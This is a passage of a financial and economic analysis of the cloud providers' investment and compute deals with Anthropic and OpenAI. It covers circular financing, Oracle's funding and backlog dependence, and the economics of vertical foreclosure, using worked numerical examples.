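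The clouds' influence over Anthropic comes from their roles other than shareholder. In its prospectus, Anthropic described the three companies as investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once. It warned that they might put their own computing needs first, and that they can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on the platforms they run. What Amazon already learns by running Claude for its customers probably matters more to it than a vote at the annual meeting would.

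### What "primary" means

Anthropic has called AWS its primary cloud and training partner since November 2024, and it used almost the same words in its May 2026 funding announcement. Neither Anthropic nor AWS has published a definition of the term, though their redacted contracts could contain one.

Despite AWS's title, Anthropic's minimum spending with Google is larger than its minimum with Amazon and covers a shorter period, so it is 50% higher per year. The title also doesn't give AWS first access to new models, because Bedrock has its own release schedule. Anthropic has still ordered gigawatts of TPUs and let Google and Microsoft sell Claude.

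In practice, "training partner" describes engineering work. Anthropic trains Claude on Project Rainier, a very large cluster of Trainium chips that it developed with Amazon, and its engineers have written low-level software for Trainium and advised Annapurna. This helps Amazon because a chip that has run a frontier model is easier to sell to other customers. Anthropic's duty to pay comes from the $110 billion minimum, not the title. "Partner" means more in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which also includes Azure's head start.

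### Why nobody got exclusive rights

Anthropic was in a stronger position when it negotiated with Amazon than OpenAI had been with Microsoft in 2019, because Anthropic was already renting machines from Google, which also owned shares in the company. To become the sole supplier, Amazon would have had to persuade Anthropic to stop renting from an existing investor.

If Anthropic gave one cloud provider the sole right to sell Claude, it would now lose a large part of its sales. Some customers of the other two would switch providers or buy directly from Anthropic, but many would probably choose another model. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and 44% over the first nine months. This implies a share of about 40% in the third quarter, so direct sales have recently grown faster.

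Amazon got a low price instead. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that it invested at a valuation of $350 billion, when other investors had offered more than $800 billion. At $800 billion, the shares Amazon bought for $5 billion would have cost about $11 billion. Anthropic probably accepted because Amazon could supply chips as well as money. GeekWire noted that an OpenAI memo had claimed the week before that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not buying enough computing power. A competitor's memo is a poor source for that, but the size of Anthropic's later orders suggests that it did want much more.

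A single provider also probably could not have met the demand. Anthropic has signed commitments of $895.4 billion for computing and infrastructure, and the three clouds' minimums are only 31% of that. SpaceX will rent it Nvidia GPUs for up to $120.5 billion, although either side can cancel from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also agreed to $125.2 billion in leases for a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners run data centres for it alone. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to different chips, which makes it practical to use several suppliers. The software would lose much of its value under an exclusive contract.

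### How an investment returns as revenue

A cloud provider that invests in a lab first pays cash for new shares or notes. This swaps one asset for another, so it changes neither revenue nor profit. The lab pools the money with customer payments and other investors' money. It then signs a computing contract, which adds to the cloud provider's backlog. As the provider supplies the computing, it bills the lab and records revenue. Later the lab sells shares to other investors at a higher price, and the provider raises the recorded value of its holding to match.

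Suppose a cloud invests $10 in a lab, and the lab spends $8 of it on that cloud. Providing the service costs the cloud $5 in cash. A new funding round then raises the value of the holding from $10 to $25. (The $5 and the $25 are invented.)

| Event | Cloud's cash | Cloud's revenue | Cloud's profit before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys shares for $10 | −$10 | – | – |
| Lab pays for computing | +$8 | +$8 | +$8 |
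| Cloud pays its costs | −$5 | – | −$5 |
| Holding rises to $25 | – | – | +$15 |
| Total | −$7 | $8 | $18 |

The cloud reports a profit of $18 and has $7 less cash than when it started. Only $3 of the profit comes from renting out machines. The cloud owns shares worth $25 on paper, but it may not be able to sell them at that price. If the lab goes bankrupt instead, the cloud writes off its $10 and reports a loss of $7, the same as the cash it lost.

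In the example, free cash flow is $3, which makes the deal look better than it was. The usual formula subtracts spending on buildings and equipment but not purchases of shares, so it includes the lab's $8 but not the cloud's $10.

In an extreme form of this arrangement, the supplier never hands over cash. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic as payment for chip rent. Anthropic owes 9% interest on the notes and cannot use this financing for anything else. Amazon also holds Anthropic notes, and if Anthropic has to repay them, Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under some commercial contracts.

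### The gains that the three companies reported

Like the $15 in the example, Microsoft's $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in the quarter to June 2026 raised its profit but brought in no cash. Anthropic raised money that quarter at a valuation of $965 billion, which gave existing investors a new price for valuing their stakes.

Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by about $50.5 billion in the same quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which quotes Amazon's filing. The next quarter had no new funding round, and the adjustment was only $39 million. Amazon's net income fell by 2.4%, although AWS's operating income rose by 55%. Net income fell mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included the $9.5 billion Anthropic gain, as Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reported.

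Most of Amazon's gain on Anthropic has not yet counted as profit. Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than thirteen times what it had invested. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) divides this into $92.5 billion of preferred shares and $146.2 billion of notes. Amazon updates the value of the notes every quarter, but under US accounting rules gains on such notes are normally added directly to shareholders' equity and count as profit only when the holder converts or sells the notes.

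The notes have the opposite effect on Anthropic. They can become Anthropic shares, so its debt to Amazon grows when those shares become more valuable. Anthropic recorded a $94.3 billion charge for this growth in the first nine months of 2026, which explains most of its net loss but used no cash. Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did on the same day. Some difference is normal because the two companies use different methods, but the gap shows how rough these values were before the shares had a market price.

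Alphabet's figures are harder to interpret because its 2026 filings do not name Anthropic, so outsiders cannot separate that holding from its stake in SpaceX. Alphabet gained $99.03 billion in the June quarter on stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). It then lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the September quarter, so its net income fell by 24% even though its operating income rose by 30%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Amazon recorded no fall in Anthropic's price that quarter, so Alphabet's loss probably came from SpaceX or another company.

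These gains will now depend on Anthropic's share price. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That added more than $100 billion to the value of Amazon's and Google's holdings in one morning. A fall of the same size would remove it as quickly, and could give Alphabet or Amazon a bad quarter even if its cloud business did well.

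### The argument about circular deals

Critics call such deals circular because the supplier provides some of the money its customer uses to pay it. Cloud revenue and backlog then overstate demand from independent customers. The higher backlog helps justify more data centres, and the lab's higher valuation makes it easier to raise money for the next contract. Before the prospectus came out, Cape Fear Advisors asked in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* how much of Anthropic's costs go to its own investors. Kahn (2026) adds in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's bills are fixed for years while its customers can leave at any time.

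The usual reply is that Anthropic pays with its customers' money. The deals also differ from sham sales, in which two companies pass the same money back and forth for nothing useful, because Anthropic gets computing power and gives up shares. Whether the investments inflate the clouds' revenue depends on whether Anthropic would have bought the same capacity without them.

One test is to compare what each provider has invested with what Anthropic must spend there.

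| Provider | Invested | Minimum spending | Investment as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion | $110.0 billion | 16% |
| Google | $33 billion | $121.3 billion | 27% |
| Microsoft | $5 billion to $11 billion | $44.9 billion | 11% to 24% |
| Total | $56 billion to $62 billion | $276.2 billion | 20% to 22% |

Even if Anthropic spent every dollar from the three clouds on their services, about four fifths of the minimum would have to come from elsewhere. The share would be about 30% if Amazon and Google also paid the rest of what they have offered. By comparison, Amazon's investment in OpenAI could cover half of the extra spending in their deal.

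Another test is to compare Anthropic's revenue with its computing costs. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, Zinner reports, so investors were covering most of that cost. The table shows the 2026 figures, with the first quarter calculated by subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Cost as a share of revenue |
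|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | About 72% |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

Anthropic's revenue therefore covers its computing bill, at least for now. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still had $131 billion. On those figures, it has spent only about $10 billion of investors' money. Amazon and Google alone had invested $41 billion before the listing, so most of the clouds' money was still unspent.

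Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use and products, so Anthropic's revenue could include some of the same circular money. But the effect would have to be very large to change the result. Without any sales through cloud marketplaces, which were about $6.8 billion in the third quarter, Anthropic would still have had around $10.2 billion, slightly more than its computing bill. Excluding all of those sales is stricter than necessary, since most marketplace buyers are presumably ordinary businesses.

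The deals are also a modest part of the clouds' business today. Spread evenly over the contracts, Anthropic's minimums equal about 13% of Google Cloud's current yearly revenue, 6% of AWS's and 5% of Azure's. They matter more for backlog. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum with Amazon is about 19% of AWS's backlog, and OpenAI's AWS contracts are worth another $138 billion. Together the two labs, both of which Amazon has invested in, could account for over 40% of that backlog.

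The critics have a stronger case about the coming year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss. The loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, and it followed $5 billion of spending on short-term computing capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Commitments of $69.8 billion fall due in the twelve months from the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. To keep computing at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $120 billion in sales over that period, and more if it buys extra capacity.

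Anthropic can pay even if it misses that figure. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the public offering and private sale then raised almost $120 billion, most of it for the company. But if sales stopped growing, it would be paying its cloud bills with investors' money, including Google's and Amazon's. Google could hold back its remaining instalments if Anthropic missed its revenue targets. Amazon's remaining $15 billion depends on capacity instead, so those payments could continue as long as the machines kept arriving.

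## Oracle: renting to AI labs without a competing model

Oracle has no frontier model that competes with the labs it supplies, and most of its business has little to do with AI labs. Its revenue in the year to May 2026 was $67.4 billion, about half of it from the cloud. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US regulator, divides the cloud half almost evenly between infrastructure (the machines, storage and databases that customers rent) and applications such as accounting and payroll software. Most of the other half comes from companies that run Oracle's software on their own computers and pay a yearly fee for support, which nearly all of them renew.

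Oracle also sells its database inside rival clouds. A bank, for example, can run its Oracle database in another provider's data centres, next to the AI models it uses there. Oracle reported that revenue from this service grew 531% in the year to February 2026, though growth that fast usually starts from a small base.

Oracle's database customers can connect whichever language model they like, and its cloud resells models from Google, Meta and xAI. In October it announced Oracle AI Workspace, a product linked to OpenAI, according to クラウド Watch's *「Oracle AI World 2026」2日目、OpenAI連携の「Oracle AI Workspace」発表やOCIへのGoogle TPU導入を明らかに* (2026). Oracle doesn't seem to be preparing a frontier model of its own. It spent $2.4 billion on research across all its products in the summer quarter, 4% less than a year earlier.

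### The OpenAI contract

OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, according to *Oracle Moves To Silence Funding Doubts Over $300 Billion OpenAI Computing Deal* (Scott, 2026). OpenAI could sign the deal because Microsoft had given up its role as sole supplier in January 2025. That July, OpenAI and Oracle announced 4.5 gigawatts of new capacity, in addition to the campus they were already building at Abilene, Texas. Oracle's backlog then rose by $317 billion in one quarter, to $455 billion, and GuruFocus attributed the whole rise to OpenAI.

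The contract's exact start date does not seem to be public, but press reports at the time put it in 2027. CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* links the contract to Oracle's forecast that its cloud infrastructure revenue will grow 126% in fiscal 2028, which runs from June 2027 to May 2028. Oracle (2025) published that forecast in September 2025 and raised it five weeks later.

| Fiscal year | Forecast, September 2025 | Forecast, October 2025 | Actual |
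|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $18 billion | $18 billion | $18.1 billion |
| 2027 | $32 billion | $34 billion | $7.4 billion in the first quarter |
| 2028 | $73 billion | $77 billion | – |
| 2029 | $114 billion | $129 billion | – |
| 2030 | $144 billion | $166 billion | – |

Oracle has kept to this plan so far. It needs about $8.9 billion in each of the next three quarters to reach $34 billion this year. The OpenAI contract matters from 2028 on. If OpenAI paid in equal annual amounts, it would owe $60 billion a year, more than a third of the infrastructure revenue Oracle forecast for 2030.

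OpenAI's yearly payments to Oracle would also exceed its current annual revenue. OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to pass $40 billion this year, and it has promised another $250 billion to Microsoft and $138 billion to Amazon. It can pay all three only if its sales grow several times over or lenders and investors keep funding it.

### Abilene and the sites after it

Abilene is the site furthest along. By September, Oracle had finished six of its eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or 75% of the planned capacity, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of Oracle's earnings call. That implies a little over 800 megawatts for the full campus. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs there in the summer quarter, nearly twice as many as in the quarter before.

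In November, Oracle publicly repeated what Magouyrk had told analysts, that OpenAI trained its Astra model at Abilene. Oracle is advertising its own data centre, but where Astra was trained matters because a supplier that could only keep scattered machines running could not support a training run of that size.

The next campus is in Shackelford County, also in Texas. Oracle called it "gigawatt-scale" and said it had all its permits and would receive the first racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip system, within weeks. In autumn 2025 the partners also announced sites in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. OpenAI already uses Abilene, but most of the 4.5 gigawatts it ordered in 2025 is still to come.

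Oracle told investors in October that it would add 7 gigawatts of capacity for all its customers and have more than 10 by the end of fiscal 2028, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). To add all 7 by then, it would have to deliver about a gigawatt every quarter. It delivered 0.85 in the summer, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter.

### Paying before the rent arrives

Oracle rents nearly all of its roughly 181 data centre locations. A developer typically borrows the money, constructs the building and starts charging Oracle once the building is ready. In 2025, GuruFocus reported talks to borrow $38 billion for sites in Texas and Wisconsin. Oracle mostly has to fund the equipment inside, above all the chips, and pay for it before customers can use it.

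In fiscal 2026 Oracle spent $55.7 billion on equipment, while its operations brought in $32.0 billion, so its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. It raised $43 billion of debt and about $5 billion from preferred shares, which later convert into ordinary ones. Its total debt rose from $93 billion to $130 billion in the twelve months to May 2026. It now pays $1.4 billion a quarter in interest, 55% more than a year earlier.

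More debt would have put Oracle's credit rating at risk, so it sold new shares. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June the company planned to raise another $40 billion, including $20 billion from a share sale. Oracle completed that sale over the summer by gradually selling the shares on the stock market at the going price. It doesn't have to repay shareholders as it does lenders, but existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company.

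Customers also supply some of the money. Some pay in advance, and Oracle uses the payment to buy the chips it will rent to them. Others buy the chips themselves and pay Oracle for space, power, networking and maintenance. By June these contracts were worth $75 billion, according to Zacks. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of further AI contracts over the summer, the "vast majority" of them of these two kinds, according to AlphaSense's summary. The total is therefore now probably a little over $100 billion, or about a sixth of the backlog. Most of the $300 billion from OpenAI must therefore be on ordinary terms, under which Oracle buys the chips before it receives the rent.

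Prepayments make Oracle's cash position look better than its business alone would. Oracle (2026) received $11.4 billion of them between June and August and counted the money as cash from operations. Free cash flow for the quarter was minus $5.4 billion, and would have been minus $16.8 billion without the prepayments. Oracle still has to provide the computing that this money paid for, and will receive no further cash for it.

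In vendor financing, equipment suppliers let Oracle pay later or lend it the purchase price. Oracle already did this on a small scale with the manufacturers that assemble its servers. The table compares what happens under each arrangement if a customer fails.

| Source of the money | Who pays for the chips at first | What Oracle owes | If the customer stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds and loans | Lenders | Interest and repayment | Oracle still owes the lenders |
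| New shares | Shareholders | No fixed amount | The shares lose value, but Oracle has no debt to repay |
| Customer prepayment | The customer | The computing service | Oracle has the chips and, depending on the contract, some or all of the money |
| Customer's own chips | The customer | Space, power and maintenance | Oracle loses a smaller rent but still leases the building |
| Vendor financing | The supplier | Payment at a later date | Oracle still owes the supplier |

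### The claim to be fully funded

Investors had worried about Oracle's spending for most of the year. In March, Gerut (2026) noted in *Oracle blows investors away with 22% 'hyper growth'* that Oracle had reported its best quarter in 15 years, but that its free cash flow had fallen to minus $24.7 billion. In June, Sherwood News wrote that the cash drain kept Wall Street anxious about Oracle's debt, even though managers stressed that customers and partners were paying for most of the new hardware. By late October, the shares had lost about 60% of their value in a year.

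Oracle tried to answer these worries at its investor day on 28 October. It said capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028). It expected at least $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029, when most analysts had expected a negative figure, and planned to fund its growth from its own cash from then on. It would raise at most another $20 billion by the end of fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt, not counting loans that replace old ones. Its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, called this the final amount. The shares rose 10.7% that day. Oracle (2026) also forecast revenue of at least $225 billion in fiscal 2030, the same target as a year earlier.

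Oracle raised the $20 billion in November. On 20 November, a minute after the US stock market closed, it said in a statement that it had all the money it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract and that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) noted that Oracle did not say which reports it meant. Oracle probably expected a story about suppliers lending it more money, because it also said that any further talks with vendors were "just additional options" and that it could deliver without them. *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (EconoTimes, 2026) described the vendor financing as planned, while Oracle said it was in place. Both could be right if Oracle has signed the agreements but not yet used the credit.

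The claim looks sound for the current fiscal year. Oracle has to spend another $62 billion to $67 billion by the end of May 2027 to meet its forecast. It had $37 billion in cash and securities at the end of August and has raised $20 billion since, so it still needs $5 billion to $10 billion. Its operations brought in more than that, $24 billion, in the same nine months a year earlier.

Fiscal 2028 is harder to fund because capital spending will still be at its peak and Oracle will have used up much of its cash. Cash from operations, customers' advance payments and suppliers' credit will then have to cover nearly everything it buys. Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive at about the time the OpenAI contract grows quickly, so the forecast presumably assumes that OpenAI pays on time. Even if Oracle is fully funded and can buy the machines, OpenAI may be unable to afford to rent them.

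Oracle has also underestimated its spending before. In the autumn of 2025 it expected to spend $35 billion on equipment in fiscal 2026, but it spent nearly $56 billion, mainly because it had signed many more contracts in the meantime. If that happens again, Oracle's promise to raise no more money would force it to turn down orders or ask more customers to pay in advance. Its claim in the November statement to be the first fully funded hyperscaler is also odd, because Microsoft still brings in more cash from its operations than it spends on equipment.

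### How much each cloud depends on a few labs

Oracle's backlog was $638 billion at the end of May, as the Miami Herald reported, and $664 billion at the end of August. OpenAI's $300 billion contract is about 45% of the August figure, down from about two thirds of the backlog when the companies signed it, so Oracle has become less dependent on OpenAI, unless OpenAI has ordered more since. In October 2025 Oracle announced another $65 billion of contracts with four customers. According to CreditSights, one was Meta and none was OpenAI.

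The other three providers depend on AI labs too. OpenAI made up 45% of Microsoft's backlog in January 2026. Microsoft's backlog grew 84% in the year to June, or 25% without OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI still accounted for at least 32% of the total (1 − 1.25/1.84). Google's cloud backlog reached $514 billion in July. Anthropic's minimum commitment of $121.3 billion would be 24% of that, and its share could be much higher because Anthropic has also ordered TPU capacity for later years. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon and OpenAI's contracts could make up 43% of Amazon's backlog of roughly $580 billion.

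The table shows each backlog divided by annual cloud revenue, estimated as four times the latest quarter's. The last column shows the same ratio without the commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | Backlog | Yearly cloud revenue | Backlog in years of revenue | Share from OpenAI and Anthropic | Years of revenue without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $664 billion | $46 billion | 14.3 | 45% (OpenAI) | 7.8 |
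| Google | $514 billion | $123 billion | 4.2 | At least 24% (Anthropic) | Up to 3.2 |
| Amazon | About $580 billion | $184 billion | 3.2 | About 43% (both) | 1.8 |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | $256 billion | 2.6 | At least 39% (both) | Up to 1.6 |

The comparison is rough. Google's backlog is from the end of June and its revenue from the following quarter. Microsoft's backlog includes office software, so the table uses the revenue of the whole Microsoft Cloud. The ratio would be 5.1 for Microsoft with only Azure's revenue, and 22.5 for Oracle with only its infrastructure revenue. Oracle has the highest ratio by a wide margin on either measure, and would still have the highest if OpenAI cancelled all its contracts.

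A ratio of 14 means that Oracle could not deliver its backlog in a reasonable time with the cloud it has now. It has to build one several times as large, mostly with outside funding, and its customers must still want the capacity when it is ready. Amazon and Microsoft could deliver their backlogs in about three years without growing, although in practice their existing machines are busy serving other customers.

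The companies differ much less in the share that comes from the labs. Amazon's 43% is almost the same as Oracle's 45%, but Amazon has split its risk between two rivals. If Claude takes customers from ChatGPT, Amazon may lose some of OpenAI's spending but gain some from Anthropic. Oracle has no known contract with Anthropic. The other three providers also own stakes in the labs, so they lose more if a lab fails and gain more if it does well, while Oracle only collects rent.

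OpenAI and Anthropic together account for at least 38% of the four companies' combined backlog of about $2.4 trillion, so trouble at one lab would affect several clouds at once.

### If OpenAI could not pay

Oracle's machines are easy to rent. The company told analysts in September that customers were renewing their GPU contracts, or new customers were taking over the GPUs, at prices 20% higher than before. If OpenAI gave up a site today, Oracle could probably rent it to someone else, and might earn more.

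That is a good answer only if the problem is limited to OpenAI. If OpenAI fails because demand for AI is lower than the industry expected, GPU prices would be falling. Microsoft and Amazon would have lost the same customer and would also be trying to rent out their idle machines.

Oracle's own figures give a rough idea of what it could lose. Under the contract, OpenAI pays $67 billion over five years for each of the 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion a year. In the fifteen months to August, Oracle spent $84 billion on equipment and delivered about 2 gigawatts, so each gigawatt cost it around $42 billion. At that price, OpenAI would have to pay for more than three years to cover the equipment alone, not counting electricity, buildings and interest. If OpenAI stopped paying after two years, Oracle would be about $15 billion short on each gigawatt and would have to recover that from two-year-old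 chips. The estimate could be well off in either direction, because some of the $84 billion went on sites that have not opened yet and newer chips may cost more.

Oracle's commitments to buildings last longer than its commitments to chips. In December 2025 it disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, almost all for data centres, with terms of 15 to 19 years. OpenAI's contract lasts five years. Oracle warned in its annual report that its leases typically do not match its customer contracts in length or price, that it may be unable to pass the space on if a customer leaves, and that some customers have heavy debts of their own. Such warnings are standard, but the difference in length between these leases and OpenAI's contract is large.

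Oracle's older businesses give it some protection. Software support brought in $4.9 billion in the summer quarter, more than three times Oracle's interest bill. If OpenAI paid late, Oracle could probably keep paying its lenders for some time, though not while also buying chips at the current rate.

A lab that rents from Oracle doesn't have to worry that its supplier will keep the best chips for its own competing model. Anthropic warned its investors about this risk at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Oracle may still favor some customers. OpenAI accounts for so much of Oracle's future revenue that Oracle has a strong reason to deliver OpenAI's sites first, and to renegotiate rather than cut OpenAI off if it falls behind on payments.

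But a competing model is also useful to a cloud provider when a customer fails. Google could use the idle machines to run Gemini in Search, and Microsoft could use them for Copilot. They would lose the expected rent, but they could buy fewer chips for their own products. Oracle has no product of its own that could use a gigawatt of computing capacity, so it would have to find another tenant, and only a handful of companies rent on that scale.

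## When a cloud gains by favouring its own models

Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to labs that compete with them, and each could use the same chips for its own products. Economists call it foreclosure when a company helps its own product by withholding something its rivals need, or by supplying it on worse terms. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) gives the example of the large American airlines that once owned the computer systems travel agents used to book flights. Smaller airlines were thought to pay high prices for access and to be listed where few agents looked. In 1984 the regulator tried to impose equal treatment but let the airlines keep the systems. A cloud could do something similar by making its own model the default in an office program.

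A cloud that refuses to supply a rival AI lab hurts it most when the lab cannot get computing power anywhere else. No cloud is the only source, but when chips are short everywhere, a lab that loses one supplier may wait a long time for another.

### The argument that there is only one profit

In the 1970s the American legal scholars Robert Bork and Richard Posner argued that a monopolist does not gain by taking over the next stage of its industry. They reasoned that final customers will pay only so much, and that the monopolist can already collect all the available profit through the price of the input it sells. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) traces their argument to a 1957 article.

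Suppose one cloud is the only source of computing power, and customers pay an AI lab $10 for a unit of AI work. The computing costs the cloud $2, and the lab's other costs are $3. The cloud can charge the lab $7 and keep the whole $5 profit. If it cuts the lab off and sells its own model at the same price and cost, it again earns $5. If customers would pay $12 for the lab's model because they prefer it, the cloud can charge the lab $9 and earn $7, so cutting the lab off would cost it $2 per unit.

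The argument assumes that the supplier is a monopolist and that its customers need a fixed amount of the input for each unit they sell. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, accepted the conclusion for such an industry but thought that few real industries were like that. Cloud computing isn't, because several large providers compete. Labs also sign multi-year contracts, so a cloud can't simply charge a lab more when its new model becomes popular.

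### How refusing can pay

Salop and Scheffman studied companies that raise their rivals' costs. A company that sells below cost to drive rivals out loses money immediately and may never recover it. If it raises their costs instead, they produce less right away, and it can gain even if they all stay in business. It also doesn't need more money than its rivals have.

In their model, one large firm faces many small ones. Raising the small firms' costs pays if

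ΔK / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)·η)) > ΔA

Here ΔK is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and ΔA is the increase in the large firm's own average cost. The large firm's market share is σ, and ε and η measure how strongly customers' demand and the small firms' output respond to price. The left side is the resulting rise in the market price. With σ = 0.5, ε = 1 and η = 2, each extra dollar of cost for the small firms raises the price by 50 cents, so the large firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than 50 cents.

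The economist Oliver Williamson gave the example of an industry-wide wage agreement that hurt small firms with many workers more than large firms with many machines. Something similar could happen with GPUs. If Google bought far more than it needed, the price might rise for everyone, but Google could fall back on its TPUs. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) analysed this kind of "overbuying". There is no good evidence that any hyperscaler buys GPUs to raise its rivals' costs, and all of them have ordinary reasons to buy as many as they can.

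Ordover, Saloner and Salop showed in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990) that refusing to supply rivals can be profitable even if they have another supplier. Suppose Microsoft stopped renting to labs. The other clouds would face less competition and could charge the labs more. The labs would pass on part of the increase, and Microsoft's own AI products would sell better. But Microsoft would then be tempted to return, undercut the other clouds and take the labs' orders. The result therefore holds only if Microsoft can commit to staying out, or at least to keeping its price high. Hart and Tirole criticised earlier models for assuming such commitments in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990).

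Hart and Tirole found another motive in the opposite problem, a monopolist that can't commit to limiting its sales. Suppose that customers will buy Q units of AI work at a price of 10 − Q dollars, and that computing costs $2 a unit. Profit is highest at 4 units, which sell for $6 each and earn $16. The cloud could sell each of two labs the computing for 2 units for $12. But once one lab has signed, the cloud and the other lab can earn more together by secretly agreeing on 3 units instead of 2. The price then falls to $5, and the lab that signed first loses $2. Labs that expect this will pay less, so the cloud earns only about $14.20. If it merges with one lab and cuts off the other, it earns the full $16.

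That case needs something close to a monopoly. Another of their cases, "scarce supplies", fits the AI industry of 2026 better. When suppliers have too little for everyone, one of them may merge with a customer so that the customer gets its scarce output. Other customers lose a source and may leave the market, and a second supplier that depended on them may then stop investing. To prevent this, the second supplier may merge with a customer too. The three clouds' large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic look a little like this, although none of the clouds controls a lab. In a glut, a supplier would instead merge with a customer to secure the customer's orders, which investments tied to spending commitments already do in part.

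A supplier may also accept a loss now to weaken a rival later. Fumagalli and Motta show in *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure* that refusing to supply an efficient rival can deprive it of profits it needs to succeed. Without that rival, the supplier may also face less competition in its original market. This motive is plausible because a lab that owns no data centres today could one day build enough to stop relying on a cloud provider, or even to rent out computing itself.

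These results show only that foreclosure is possible, not that it is likely. *The Antitrust Treatment of Vertical Restraints Beyond the Possibility Theorems* (2017) argues that economists have said little about when such models apply, so people with a commercial or political aim can choose whichever model suits them.

### The benefits of doing everything in one company

Integration can also lower prices. Suppose a service costs $2 per unit to run, and customers will buy Q units at a price of 10 − Q dollars. If a cloud and a lab each add their own margin, customers pay $8 and the two companies earn $12 between them. A single company would charge $6 and earn $16. Separate companies can get the same benefit by contract if the lab pays the cloud a lump sum and then only the running cost of each unit. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models has much the same effect because it has no fee per use.

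Hart and Tirole add that a supplier may hesitate to invest in equipment for a customer that can demand a lower price once the equipment is in place. A merger removes that risk, but the managers of the unit that loses its independence may have less reason to look for improvements. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in AI. A company that builds a model and uses it in its own products pays no internal licence fee, so it puts more work into adapting the model and learns from doing so. But if it has to use its own model, it cannot switch to a new one that may be easier to adapt. Microsoft avoids much of this problem by designing Copilot so that its model can be replaced.

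Barnett thinks the cloud providers' deals with labs divide labour sensibly, with the labs contributing expertise and the providers money and machines. He counts about 132 investments in AI companies by Microsoft and its venture capital arm between July 2019 and December 2025, several of them in rivals of OpenAI, and interprets them as hedging. He also doubts that ordinary investors would have paid for OpenAI's early growth. That is plausible for 2019 but less so today, when Anthropic has raised most of its money from investors other than the cloud providers.

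In a review of the economic literature, Riordan (2005) describes how regulators have to weigh these efficiencies against the risk of foreclosure. The balance depends on how much a particular supplier would gain from a particular refusal to supply.

### A rule for one hour on a GPU

Suppose a lab asks a cloud to rent it one more hour on a GPU. Refusing pays if

v + u·d·M > (r − c) + u·(s·R + e·P)

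| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| v | The cloud's margin if it uses the hour for its own products | $0 if the GPU would stand idle, otherwise $3 |
| u | The share of the refused computing that the lab can't buy elsewhere | 1 or 0.1 |
| d | The share of the lab's lost customers who switch to the cloud's own product | 0.3 |
| M | The cloud's margin on the customers one GPU-hour serves | $6 |
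| r | The rent for the hour | $3 |
| c | The cloud's cost of supplying it | $2 |
| R | The lab's revenue from the hour | $8 |
| P | The lab's profit from the hour | $2.40 |
| s | The cloud's share of the lab's revenue | 0.2 |
| e | The cloud's stake in the lab | 0.27 |

The left side is what the cloud gains by refusing. It can use the hour itself, and it wins some of the customers the lab can no longer serve. The right side is what the cloud gives up. It loses the rental margin even if the lab finds another supplier, but it loses its share of the lab's revenue and profit only on the computing the lab can't replace.

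If a GPU is idle and the lab has nowhere else to go, the cloud gains 0.3 × $6 = $1.80 by refusing to rent to the lab. It loses about $3.25: the $1 rental margin, $1.60 of revenue share and about $0.65 of profit from its stake in the lab. A cloud with no revenue share and no stake would lose only the $1, so it would gain by leaving the GPU idle.

| Situation | Gain from refusing | Cost with revenue share and stake | Cost with neither |
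|---|---|---|---|
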